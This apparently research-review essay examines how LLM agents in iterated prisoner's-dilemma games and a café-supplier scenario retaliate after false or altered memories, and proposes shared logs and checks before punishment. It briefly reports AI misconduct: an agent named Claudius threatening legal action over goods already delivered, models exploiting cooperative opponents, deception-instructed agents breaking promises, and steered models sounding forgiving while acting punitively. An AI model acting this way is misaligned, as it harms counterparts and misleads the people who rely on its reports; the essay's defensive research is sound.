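A developer could easily add such a warning, and it might help an agent with a false memory by giving it an innocent explanation for the supposed defection. But the warning concerned the other player's actions, whereas the café's agent, which has lost the clause about customs, needs to doubt its own record of what the roaster promised.

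### Newer models and a round that never happened

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a simpler method on newer models. They gave each model the standard points, told it what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for a one-letter answer without an explanation. They repeated this 50 times for each possible outcome and for the opening round, then worked out each model's strategy from its answers.

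The prompt described a previous round that had never taken place, so the experiment is closer to a test of false memory than it may seem. If nothing else in the prompt contradicts a false entry, the model cannot tell it from a true one and should respond to both alike.

After a round of mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after a round in which only one side had defected. The last column is calculated from those answers, assuming that the café and the roaster run the same model, that the café's agent retaliates once for something that didn't happen, and that both agents then remember everything correctly.

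| Model | Cooperated after only the counterpart defected | Cooperated after only the model defected | Average length of the quarrel, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | Never ends |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | Never ends |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | 3.2 |

Four of the five models retaliated every time the record showed a single defection. They always cooperated when it showed none, so a false memory of a defection in the last round would almost always lead them to retaliate without justification.

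How long the quarrel lasts depends mostly on what the models do next. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy goes by the name Forgiver, because it returns to cooperation after mutual defection and after its own defections. But it never lets a one-sided defection pass, so two copies take turns defecting forever, just as two tit-for-tat players do. GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, so two copies would defect against each other for good. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection and Llama 28 times, which gives their quarrels a way to end. (The figure for GPT-5 assumes that it always cooperates after mutual defection, as do both of the strategies that its answers resemble.)

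Pal and colleagues also sort the strategies into partners and rivals. A partner cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can score more against it than that copy does. A rival never scores less than its opponent. In an endless game, all five models used partner strategies. With a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, only GPT-4o and Llama still did. GPT-4o qualifies because it is so unforgiving that opponents never gain by defecting against it. The same trait makes it one of the worst models in the table at recovering from an error, so being a partner is a poor guide to how a model copes with a false memory.

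### Two rounds of memory, and a change of wording

When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, most models still responded mainly to the latest. If both players had just cooperated, four models cooperated regardless of the earlier round. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception and defected if only its counterpart had defected in the earlier round.

In normal play, Claude would seldom see a history in which its counterpart defected and both then cooperated, because Claude always retaliates in the round after a defection. A bad summary could create that history, though. If the two have cooperated twice and the summary changes the counterpart's earlier move to a defection, Claude would punish the counterpart, while the other models would not.

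GPT-5 used the second round differently, in that it was willing to cooperate after a one-sided defection if it had been the only defector in the round before. This could be very useful in the café's quarrel, where the agent retaliates in round 3 for a false memory of round 2, and the roaster defects in round 4. By round 5, the agent's two-round memory no longer includes the false entry, so the agent sees that it defected first. With two rounds of memory, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude still counted as partners in a practically endless game, but Gemini and Llama no longer did.

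These dispositions are easy to change by accident. Llama forgave about a quarter of one-sided defections in the original experiment, but none when the prompt gave a probability of the game ending, even if it was only 1%. An instruction to "play like a pro" had the same effect.

When told to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always defected, whatever had happened in the previous round. A buying agent with such an instruction might cancel the roaster's contract regardless of its notes, and an investigator could mistake a false line in those notes for the cause. The investigator could check by running the agent again with the line corrected.

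Without such instructions, these models rarely defect first. Pal and colleagues also had every pair of models play real games. No model defected when the prompt gave the game's length as at least ten rounds. When it gave the length as exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Such agents may go for months without a dispute until an error in memory causes one.

### Longer histories

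Real agents usually have a history of more than one or two rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often models cooperated after each outcome in tournaments where they could see up to 20 past moves. When each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation. After a round in which only the opponent had defected, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.4%.

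Some of that drop is a sensible response to the several programs in the tournament that defected often. The figures pool an opponent's first defection with later ones, so they probably overstate how harshly the models would treat a single false entry in a good record. In another tournament, with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected even after mutual cooperation, so it had no cooperation to withdraw in retaliation.

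In a tournament that kept bringing back a player that moved at random, GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose to 23.4% and Gemini's to 11.0%. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini learned to forgive random defections. That seems doubtful, because a model received only the history of its current match, which couldn't show that the tournament as a whole was noisy. The change could also come from a different mix of opponents, or from chance, since Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once.

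The mix of opponents probably matters a great deal. In a tournament with mostly language models, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47.3% of the time after a one-sided defection, Claude 3 Haiku 62.6%, and Gemini 9.1%. Claude 3 Haiku is a predecessor of the model that threatened Adrian Everett with legal action over goods he had delivered. A model's forgiveness in a matrix game may be a poor predictor of how it behaves when it thinks somebody has stolen its money.

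### When the model decides what its counterpart is

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* followed a model's reasoning sentence by sentence instead of recording only its final move. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs and saw only the latest ten rounds. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one moved at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one never forgave a defection. After each sentence of reasoning, the model had to pick its opponent's type from a list and choose a move.

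In one round against the program that always cooperated, the model changed its mind repeatedly for about 34 sentences before settling on the right answer. Its probability of defecting rose sharply within the next few sentences. The model was exploiting the program, having worked out that it could defect without penalty.

Most of the defection in the experiment was of this kind or was simple caution. In the last ten rounds, the model defected with an average probability of 98% against the program that always cooperated, 93% against the random one, and 73% against tit-for-tat. From these rates alone, a reader might think the model was punishing the most cooperative opponent most severely.

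The model came closer to unjustified retaliation in its games against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections filled the ten-round window, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the program that always defected, and defected in response. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one of these rounds, it held the correct view for 17 sentences, then abandoned it after noticing its own earlier defection in round 3. Across all the rounds against tit-for-tat, reasoning lowered the probability of cooperation, the best move, from 71% to 35%.

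The researchers didn't plant any false entries, so the effect of one has to be inferred. Each entry in the window is evidence about the kind of counterpart the model faces, so a defection falsely recorded for a tit-for-tat player would make "always defects" look more likely. The experiment suggests that the model seldom revises such a conclusion once it has settled on one, and its confidence grew over the rounds whether it was right or wrong. Even after the false entry left the window, the real defections it had provoked could remain.

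A false record of defection could also protect a counterpart that always cooperates. It would make the counterpart look less like an easy victim, so the model might exploit it less. Testing this would require running the same game with and without the false entry, against several kinds of opponent. A larger model would also be worth testing, since current frontier models may be much better at recognising tit-for-tat.

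### When moves go wrong at random

Other experimenters have flipped some of the players' moves at random, as Knight and colleagues did with the entries to Axelrod's tournament. These experiments introduce errors into the moves rather than into anyone's memory, but they are still the best evidence on how language models end a cycle of retaliation that no player meant to start.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in thirty-round games where each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The prompt warned that either player could take an unintended action. Even so, players with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection only 9% of the time when they couldn't communicate, and 22% of the time when each could send one sentence per round.

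A warning about mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 cooperate again, but it was far from enough for the Gemma players. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 faced a program that kept cooperating, while each Gemma player faced another Gemma player that retaliated.

In one game without messages, a player defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept alternating, but by round 20 each model had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

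The message helped because it was about the next move, so the players didn't need to agree on who had started the quarrel. An apology is difficult after a false memory because it does require that agreement. The roaster could offer to deliver the next order on normal terms without admitting that it broke a promise. But the café's agent would have to believe the offer, which may be a lie. Players told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral players. An agent that falsely remembers being cheated has reason to think an honest roaster is deceptive.

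The experiment also contained a kind of false record. After a flip, the history shown to a player recorded that it "chose" to defect. The player had defected, but only because the flip replaced its decision to cooperate. None of the reported rates isolates players' reactions to these entries.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested newer models with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). The models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes and turned them into computer programs, rather than choosing individual moves. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with or without a 10% chance that each move would be flipped. In simulated populations of 12 players, attitudes that scored well spread until one took over. The table shows how often the aggressive and cooperative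 attitudes took over under the plainest of three prompting styles.

| Model | Aggressive, no flips | Aggressive, with flips | Cooperative, no flips | Cooperative, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 53% | 47% |

Flipped moves helped the aggressive strategies in all 12 combinations of model and prompting style. Cooperative takeovers fell most, from 70% to 42%, when GPT-5.4 Mini criticised and rewrote its own strategies. They did not fall when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same procedure, so the rewriting itself may not have caused the drop.

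These results show that random errors still favour aggression when recent models write the rules. The success of an aggressive strategy doesn't measure how often the programs retaliate, because such a strategy can also spread by exploiting players that forgive too much. The programs also read every past move exactly, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes a model might make when it reads a record itself.

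### Sounding forgiving

A developer could try to make the model itself more forgiving. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity in a direction associated with a trait, here forgiveness. A GPT model acting as judge rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving in every game. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving in a trust game after a betrayal, a game in which punishment was costly, and a game about choosing partners.

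So an agent could send the roaster a gracious email about the missed delivery and still cancel the contract. The café should look at the orders the agent places to find out whether it has forgiven the roaster.

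## What agents do when the record of the game is altered

In 2026, two research teams altered the history that agents saw and changed nothing else in the game. One replaced real defections with invented cooperation, and the agents cooperated far more. The other deleted real defections and saw almost no change. Neither team added a broken promise to the history of an honest counterpart, which is what a bad summary did in the café case.

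### Seventy-eight invented rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They used seven open models and four games, and told the players that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. They also varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the players saw more past rounds.

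A longer history contains both more text and more defections. To find out which mattered, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds and changed its contents. They used the Trust Game, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 10 points and mutual defection pays 4, while one of the two players can get 20 by defecting alone. They replaced the oldest 78 rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, changed the points to match, and left the latest two rounds unchanged. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated. The last column comes from games in which the players saw only two real rounds.

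| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented history, although Mistral's gain was small. The edit both removed real defections and added cooperation that never happened, and the last column helps to separate these effects. Llama 3.3 cooperated about half the time when its older history was removed and it saw only two rounds, but almost always when 78 invented rounds preceded the same two. The invented rounds also made a large difference for Llama 4 Scout and Gemma, so these models were responding to the false information and not just to the removal of defections.

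The game probably magnified the effect. Both players were copies of one model, and apparently both saw the edited history, so each faced a counterpart whose record of past play was just as favorable. Once they started to cooperate, the two real rounds in view were usually cooperative too. At the café, only the buyer's record is wrong, and the roaster will respond to what the buyer does.

Smaller edits had much less effect. With 40 invented rounds and 40 real ones, Gemma and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in only 11% to 12% of rounds. With two invented rounds and 78 real ones, no model's cooperation rate moved more than five percentage points from its original level. A couple of false entries evidently can't restore cooperation in a relationship that has gone badly for a long time. A couple of false defections might still do harm in a good relationship, where they would be the only defections on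 record. The invented rounds were also always the oldest, and false entries about more recent rounds might have a larger effect.

### Invented defections

In one control, Liu and colleagues also invented defections. They used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower amount, with a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the other. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation. Each invented round showed both players claiming 5 or both claiming 2, in a mix based on how the models really played. The table again shows cooperation rates, and in the last two columns the models could still see two real rounds.

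| Model | 80 real rounds | Invented cooperation only | Invented cooperation and defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 52.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7% | 41.8% | 3.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral cooperated much less when the invented history included defections than when it didn't. But they didn't cooperate less than they had with their real records, which were already full of defections, so the control doesn't show that a false defection can reduce cooperation between agents that have really been cooperating.

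The two Llama models could have shown this, since they cooperated almost all the time. But an invented history based on their play would therefore have contained hardly any defections, so their steady cooperation doesn't show that they would ignore an invented defection. The invented defections were also mutual, and a player who reads that both sides claimed 2 has no particular grievance against the other.

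### Reasoning before a move

The agents in these tests wrote out their reasoning before each move. Liu and colleagues repeated the games with real histories and asked for only the move. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it gave only its move, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first.

That was the largest drop they found. They also list the worst game for each model, which makes reasoning look more harmful than it was overall. Across all 28 combinations of model and game, with 80 rounds in view, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17, higher in four and the same in seven. Some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In a game about paying into a shared pool, Gemma's cooperation rose from zero without reasoning to 53% with it.

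The pattern appears in more than one experiment. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of Llama 3 70B played a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The copies cooperated in every round when they gave only a move and in almost none when they reasoned step by step.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra text to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. If so, a false record of a defection might provoke more retaliation from an agent that reasons at length. But reasoning could also help an agent notice that an entry doesn't fit the rest of its history. The tests with invented rounds can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the agents wrote out their reasoning in every test.

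The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about future rounds, all taken from the shared-pool game. With 80 real rounds in view, its cooperation in the Trust Game rose from 34.8% to 100%. A model like this would probably keep cooperating even if the record showed a defection that never happened. It might also keep cooperating after a real defection, since it played only against copies of itself and nearly all reasoning of the kind selected for training ended in a decision to cooperate. A café using an agent that always cooperates would therefore depend on its suppliers being honest.

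### Deleting the record of a cheat

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) removed bad entries from the record without inventing good ones. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash played 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19, against a program that always defected. At round 14 the researchers either altered the history in one of three ways or left it unchanged as a control.

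Half the agents received the history in their prompts, and the other half never received any history. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from the rounds before the alteration to the rounds after it.

| What happened at round 14 | All agents | Agents shown the history | Agents shown no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
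| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Across all agents, deleting the defections made only a 0.3-point difference compared with the control. Monoli and colleagues conclude that the deletion came too late, because by round 14 the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that no longer depended on the record of the defections.

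The experiment can't show whether deleting the defections helped. The overall figures are a poor test because half the agents behind them had no history to delete. Among agents that did see the history, cooperation fell by about 6 points less after the deletion than in the control. But the agents without a history received the same treatment in all four conditions, and their results still differed by more than 5 points between conditions, so chance alone can produce a gap almost as large.

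The drop in cooperation after round 14 doesn't mean much either. Agents that saw the history all cooperated in round 0, before their opponent had done anything, but in the control group cooperation fell to 4% in round 1. Including round 0 considerably raises the average for the rounds before the alteration. Without it, the agents that saw the history cooperated in about 10% of rounds before the alteration and about 9% afterwards, so their cooperation was already too low to fall much further.

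The choice of opponent causes a deeper problem. The program really did defect every time, so the agents were right about it and their retaliation was justified. Defecting was also their best move, because it earned 1 point a round instead of 0. Monoli and colleagues deleted the old defections, but the program kept defecting. An agent that cooperated in round 14 would have immediately faced another defection, giving it a good reason to defect in round 15. Only the first move after the deletion could show whether agents still retaliated without the evidence, but the "after" figures average six rounds.

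Their measure of forgiveness has a similar flaw. They report that agents forgave a defection 8.3% of the time before the alteration and 7.1% afterwards, but these figures measure how often agents cooperated after they themselves had defected in the previous round, whatever their reason for switching. Since the opponent defected in every round, a true forgiveness rate would be the cooperation rate after round 0.

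### Where a grudge might survive

Monoli and colleagues write that retaliation "persists even when its evidentiary basis is removed", but also that it is "purely a function of the tokens present in the active context window". These claims seem to contradict each other, because if the agent responds only to the text in its context, deleting the evidence should end the retaliation.

Their explanation is that they deleted the evidence from only one place. Half the agents also wrote reflections on the game, and these stayed in later prompts. Such an agent could therefore have a history with no defections and still read its own earlier statement that the opponent always defects. Both claims can be true if the first is about the game history and the second is about everything in the prompt. The same thing could happen at the café if somebody corrected the delivery record but left the agent's note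 calling the roaster dishonest.

The experiment gives this explanation only weak support. After the deletion, cooperation fell by 9.33 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.79 among those that didn't. In the control, which had no deletion, it fell by 7.84 and 2.88 points. So most of the gap between the two groups is unrelated to resisting a changed record. The gap was wider after the deletion, as the explanation predicts, but the increase was smaller than the chance variation among agents without a history. A proper test would also alter the reflections, which Monoli and colleagues propose as a next step.

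The explanation would also help account for the much larger changes in *The Memory Curse*. The prompts there contained past moves and points but none of the player's earlier reasoning, so no old complaints remained after the edit. The players also had a counterpart that could return their cooperation, and the edit replaced the bad rounds with dozens of good ones rather than leaving a gap. Any of these differences could explain why editing the record changed the agents' conduct in this study but apparently not in the other.

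Of the two experiments, *The Memory Curse* gives much better evidence that a false record can change what an agent does, but its false record made agents more trusting. It does not show whether a false record of defection would make a trusting agent retaliate. That could depend on how much cooperation the rest of the record contains.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted false defections in a cooperative history and then let the agent keep playing against the counterpart it wrongly blames. Earlier experiments told models about a previous round that never happened, but a single round gives a model no cooperative history to weigh against the offence.

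Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing false memories in *From Apology to Action*, which used newer models. They told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, although no such round had taken place. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and any message, and made one move.

In some games, both players received a false history in which one had cheated the other. When the supposed cheat was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it nearly always apologised for something it hadn't done. The supposed victim then cooperated about 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. The roaster in the café's dispute has a correct history, so it would deny the offence rather than apologise.

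One result suggests that a good history can soften the reaction to a false defection. When Mistral Large 3 was told only about the round in which one player had supposedly cheated, all 30 games ended in mutual defection. Ufeoshi and colleagues also ran 480 games in which they described an earlier round, and 103 of these ended in mutual cooperation. Both players had supposedly cooperated in the earlier round in only 120 of the 480 games, but almost all of the 103 came from this group, so Mistral must have returned to cooperation in most of the 120. Twenty good rounds might protect a counterpart even better than one. But this result comes from one model, and both players had usually apologised.

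Other experiments are only superficially similar to the missing one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote artificial histories of 5 to 24 rounds to study what happens inside a model, but in each history the opponent always made the same move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters forced a player to defect in round 6 and its opponent retaliated, but the defection really happened. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) describe their agents as "gaslighted", but they misled the agents about whether a natural resource could regrow, not about another agent's actions.

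### A design that would settle it

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. An agent could play the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat program without being told which round is the last. The moves should have neutral names, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their larger models' constant cooperation depended on the words "cooperate" and "defect". After each round, the agent would write a short note about its counterpart.

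Once both sides had cooperated for 20 rounds, the experimenter would copy the game into four versions. The real past would be the same in all of them, but the agent would receive different accounts of round 15:

| Version | Game history for round 15 | Agent's note on round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Counterpart cooperated | Counterpart cooperated |
| False history | Counterpart defected | Counterpart cooperated |
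| False note | Counterpart cooperated | Counterpart defected |
| Both false | Counterpart defected | Counterpart defected |

The points in the false history would have to match the false move, since the agent might otherwise detect the change from the totals. The experimenter would then run each version for another 20 rounds and count the agent's defections. Any defections beyond those in the unaltered version would be unjustified retaliation caused by the edit. The two versions in which the history and the note disagree would show whether the agent acts on the history or the note.

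A version in which the counterpart really defected would be worth adding only if the counterpart can send messages, because a counterpart that had cooperated could then deny the offence and one that had defected could apologise. Messages made neutral players more forgiving in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, so the experimenter should run the game both with and without messages.

Correcting the record would test the claim that agents keep retaliating after the evidence for it is gone. Five rounds after the edit, the experimenter could restore only the history in some games, only the note in others, and both in the rest. Even a full correction would leave any real defections that the edit had provoked from the tit-for-tat program, so the experimenter should repeat the test against a program that always cooperates. Games against that program without the edit would show how much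 the agent exploits it anyway.

Experiments should also vary the number of false defections and where they appear, such as in the latest round or ten rounds earlier. An old defection might seem harmless to the agent because the history shows that both sides cooperated afterwards. The format of the history matters too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma study that keeps the game fixed and varies how the prompt presents past rounds, among other details. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses matched random seeds in part of its analysis, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a change from chance.

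The former study uses 30 simulations per condition, which would be enough to detect a model that nearly always retaliates, but not one that does so occasionally. If an agent never retaliated in 30 games, its true retaliation rate could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 games with no retaliation.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the test with emails and deliveries instead of numbered moves, since an agent that forgives in a game may not forgive in business. The experimenter could change one line in the agent's summary from "40 kg arrived on 14 March" to "40 kg did not arrive", even though the coffee is already in the storeroom.

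## Shared logs and checks before punishment

An agent can easily disprove a false note about a missing delivery by checking the storeroom, but it may not check. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines hallucinations of memory by the agent's habit of assuming that its memory is accurate without validating it.

An event log is a record of moves, offers and deliveries kept by the environment rather than the model. In a memory check, the agent compares a remembered event with the log, or with the present state, before it acts.

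### What goes into the log

Suppose the café and the roaster agree to share a log. Their software fills it in as things happen. The mail system adds offers, promises and acceptances, the bank adds payments, and a scanner at the storeroom door adds deliveries. Both agents can read every entry, and neither can change one. On 15 March, when the café's agent wants to cancel the contract, the log looks like this:

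| No. | Date | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Roaster's email | Offers 40 kg by 14 March, if the beans clear customs by 10 March |
| 2 | 3 March | Café's email | Accepts offer 1 |
| 3 | 4 March | Café's bank | Pays the deposit on offer 1 |
| 4 | 13 March | Customs office | Releases the beans |

Code then works out the balances and the open promises. The beans cleared customs three days too late, so the promise in entry 1 lapsed, and the list of broken promises is empty. The roaster still holds a deposit, which the café can ask about, but the café has no grounds to punish the roaster.

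Several recent designs for agents' own records use the same features. *L3M* (2026) describes a log that numbers each record, stamps it to the millisecond and lets only one process write to it. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), software can only add to the log and recomputes the current state by replaying the entries, which gives the same result every time. If the café and the roaster both replay their shared log, they should get the same list of debts. A mistaken entry stays in the log, and a later entry corrects it.

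Each entry also names its source. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory design for coding agents, starts by identifying which event occurred and who produced it, whereas most memory systems search for the passage that seems most relevant. This approach would have helped with the shared document in which an agent credited Philip Ward with a decision he never made. Such records are still unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the tracing of memories to their sources "underdeveloped" and recommends storing each memory's source, date, history of changes and any conflict with other memories.

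The software must also identify which earlier entry a new one concerns. Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately left some revisions unlinked to the facts they revised. With 5% unlinked, 10% of prompts contained an outdated value, and with 20% unlinked, 37% did. Linking a revision to the wrong fact instead hid values that were still current. An order number on every email, invoice and delivery note would remove most of this guesswork. Each entry also needs two dates, one for the event and one for its arrival in the log. In the same experiments, delivering 30% of the histories out of order cut the share of clean prompts by 13 percentage points, and sorting by the stated date reversed the drop.

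Unlike a single agent, two businesses that share a log need protection from each other. Each can keep its own copy, and each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Sharing the log also helps the businesses catch mistakes early. The roaster can read entry 1 on 3 March, twelve days before anyone is angry, and object if the customs clause is missing.

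### Letting code keep the accounts

A developer might have the model, rather than code, read the log and work out who owes what. Guo and Guo (2026) tested a similar task in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*. Their logs recorded who had granted, withdrawn or restored a service's right to write to a database, and a model had to decide whether the service currently had that right. Guessing would score 50%. Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored 72% to 86% after eight or sixteen events, but only 48% to 55% after 256 events.

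The errors were worrying because the models tended to refuse services they should have approved. In some logs, somebody granted a permission, withdrew it and later restored it. After 64 events, a 14-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 11 of the 19 services with restored permissions, and a 7-billion-parameter model refused 15. An alarmingly worded withdrawal aimed at one service also made the smaller model refuse a different service whose permission was valid. A model that read a supplier's history this way would take account of a missed delivery but not the replacement that came two days later.

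Keeping a ledger didn't help the 14-billion-parameter model. It rewrote the ledger every 16 events but did no better than guessing after 256, because it dropped items it judged inactive. But it read 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when it saw them one at a time, so Guo and Guo had models read each line separately and used code to apply the changes. Accuracy after 256 events rose to 80–89%. Two of the models scored 58% and 59% when they received the same changes, already extracted, and had to apply them to a table themselves.

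Stronger models can handle longer logs. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 95% when it read all 256 events. At 1,024 events it fell to 87%, while using the state computed by code gave 99% with about a twentieth of the tokens. Frontier models may well handle longer logs than that, but a relationship with a supplier can last for years, and code does this bookkeeping with almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into one model call per event to turn text into an entry.

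That call could also reintroduce a false memory. The lines in these logs were short and followed templates, but a roaster can bury a condition in the third paragraph of a friendly email. The log should therefore keep the original email next to the entry.

### Six steps before an accusation

The agent's software would require these steps before any punitive act, such as cancelling an order, withholding money or reporting a counterpart to the authorities:

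1. The agent cites the number of the log entry that records the offence.
2. Code confirms that the entry exists, that it concerns this counterpart, that the promise was due and that its conditions had been met.
3. The software refreshes the present state, for example by counting the stock again.
4. If the log is silent, the agent asks the counterpart and sets a deadline for the answer.
5. If the offence stands, the agent responds in proportion to it.
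6. If it doesn't stand, the agent corrects the false note.

Making these steps optional isn't enough. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on tasks such as sending a payment. The tools returned only true information but left out a fact that mattered, such as the limit on what the agent could authorise. In half of the settings, the agent could call an audit tool that supplied all the missing facts. Access to this tool reduced prohibited actions for all ten models, but they differed in how often they used it, and some acted wrongly even after obtaining the facts. It is safer for the software to block the cancellation until the agent has supplied an entry number and code has confirmed it.

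The fourth step raises the question of what an agent should do when its counterpart contradicts it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents in simulated households whose users correct them. The agent accepts a correction that its observations support and rejects one that they contradict. If they do neither, it looks for an action that could settle the question and takes it if the information is worth the effort. If no such action exists, it accepts, rejects or asks, whichever carries the least risk. Claudius made its threat without first looking for a way to settle the question.

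Even a careful check will sometimes be wrong, so punishment should be proportionate. Code can cap a claim at the value of the order, and the agent can hold back the next deposit before considering whether to end the contract. If the agent was wrong, a supplier can recover from a delayed deposit.

The last step is easy to do badly, because an agent also stores the conclusions it draws from its notes. It may conclude from "order 112 did not arrive" that the roaster is unreliable, and then that it should refuse to pay deposits. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, built a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them false, and later corrected the false ones. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when it kept an outdated conclusion after the correction, and 99.6% when the conclusion was gone.

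After a fact is corrected, the agent doesn't need to re-examine everything it has inferred. Chae and colleagues had a model record which facts materially supported each conclusion. Only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong, and the recorded links led to 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. At the greatest depth, the links covered only half of the full ancestry.

A correction may also show that the agent has already punished somebody without cause. Contrition fails after a false memory because each side believes the other defected first. With a shared log, code can determine who did, so the café's agent can see that it was at fault, apologise, and accept one retaliation without retaliating in turn.

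### No record of delivery, or a record of non-delivery

The log above has no entry for coffee arriving at the café. The coffee may not have come, the scanner may have been broken, or the driver may have left the sacks by the back door.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) deals with this by labelling the result of every lookup. A lookup can find a value, find nothing, fail, or return something out of date. If the agent lacks a piece of evidence that it needs, it may only hold off or pass the decision to a person, and must name what is missing. Whether "found nothing" counts as proof of absence depends on how much the source covers. For a delivery, the labels would work like this:

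| Result of the lookup | What the agent may conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery entry | The goods came | Drop the complaint |
| No entry, and no stock count since the due date | Nothing yet | Count the stock |
| The lookup failed | Nothing yet | Try again |
| A full count after the due date found no goods | The goods had not reached the storeroom by then | Ask the supplier |

Only the last row is a record of non-delivery, and somebody has to create it. The café's software could count the stock at closing time on each due date and log the result. *Knowing When to Yield* uses a similarly strict rule. Its agent concludes that an object is missing from a cupboard only after opening that cupboard and receiving a complete list of contents that doesn't include the object, and it draws no conclusion about any other cupboard.

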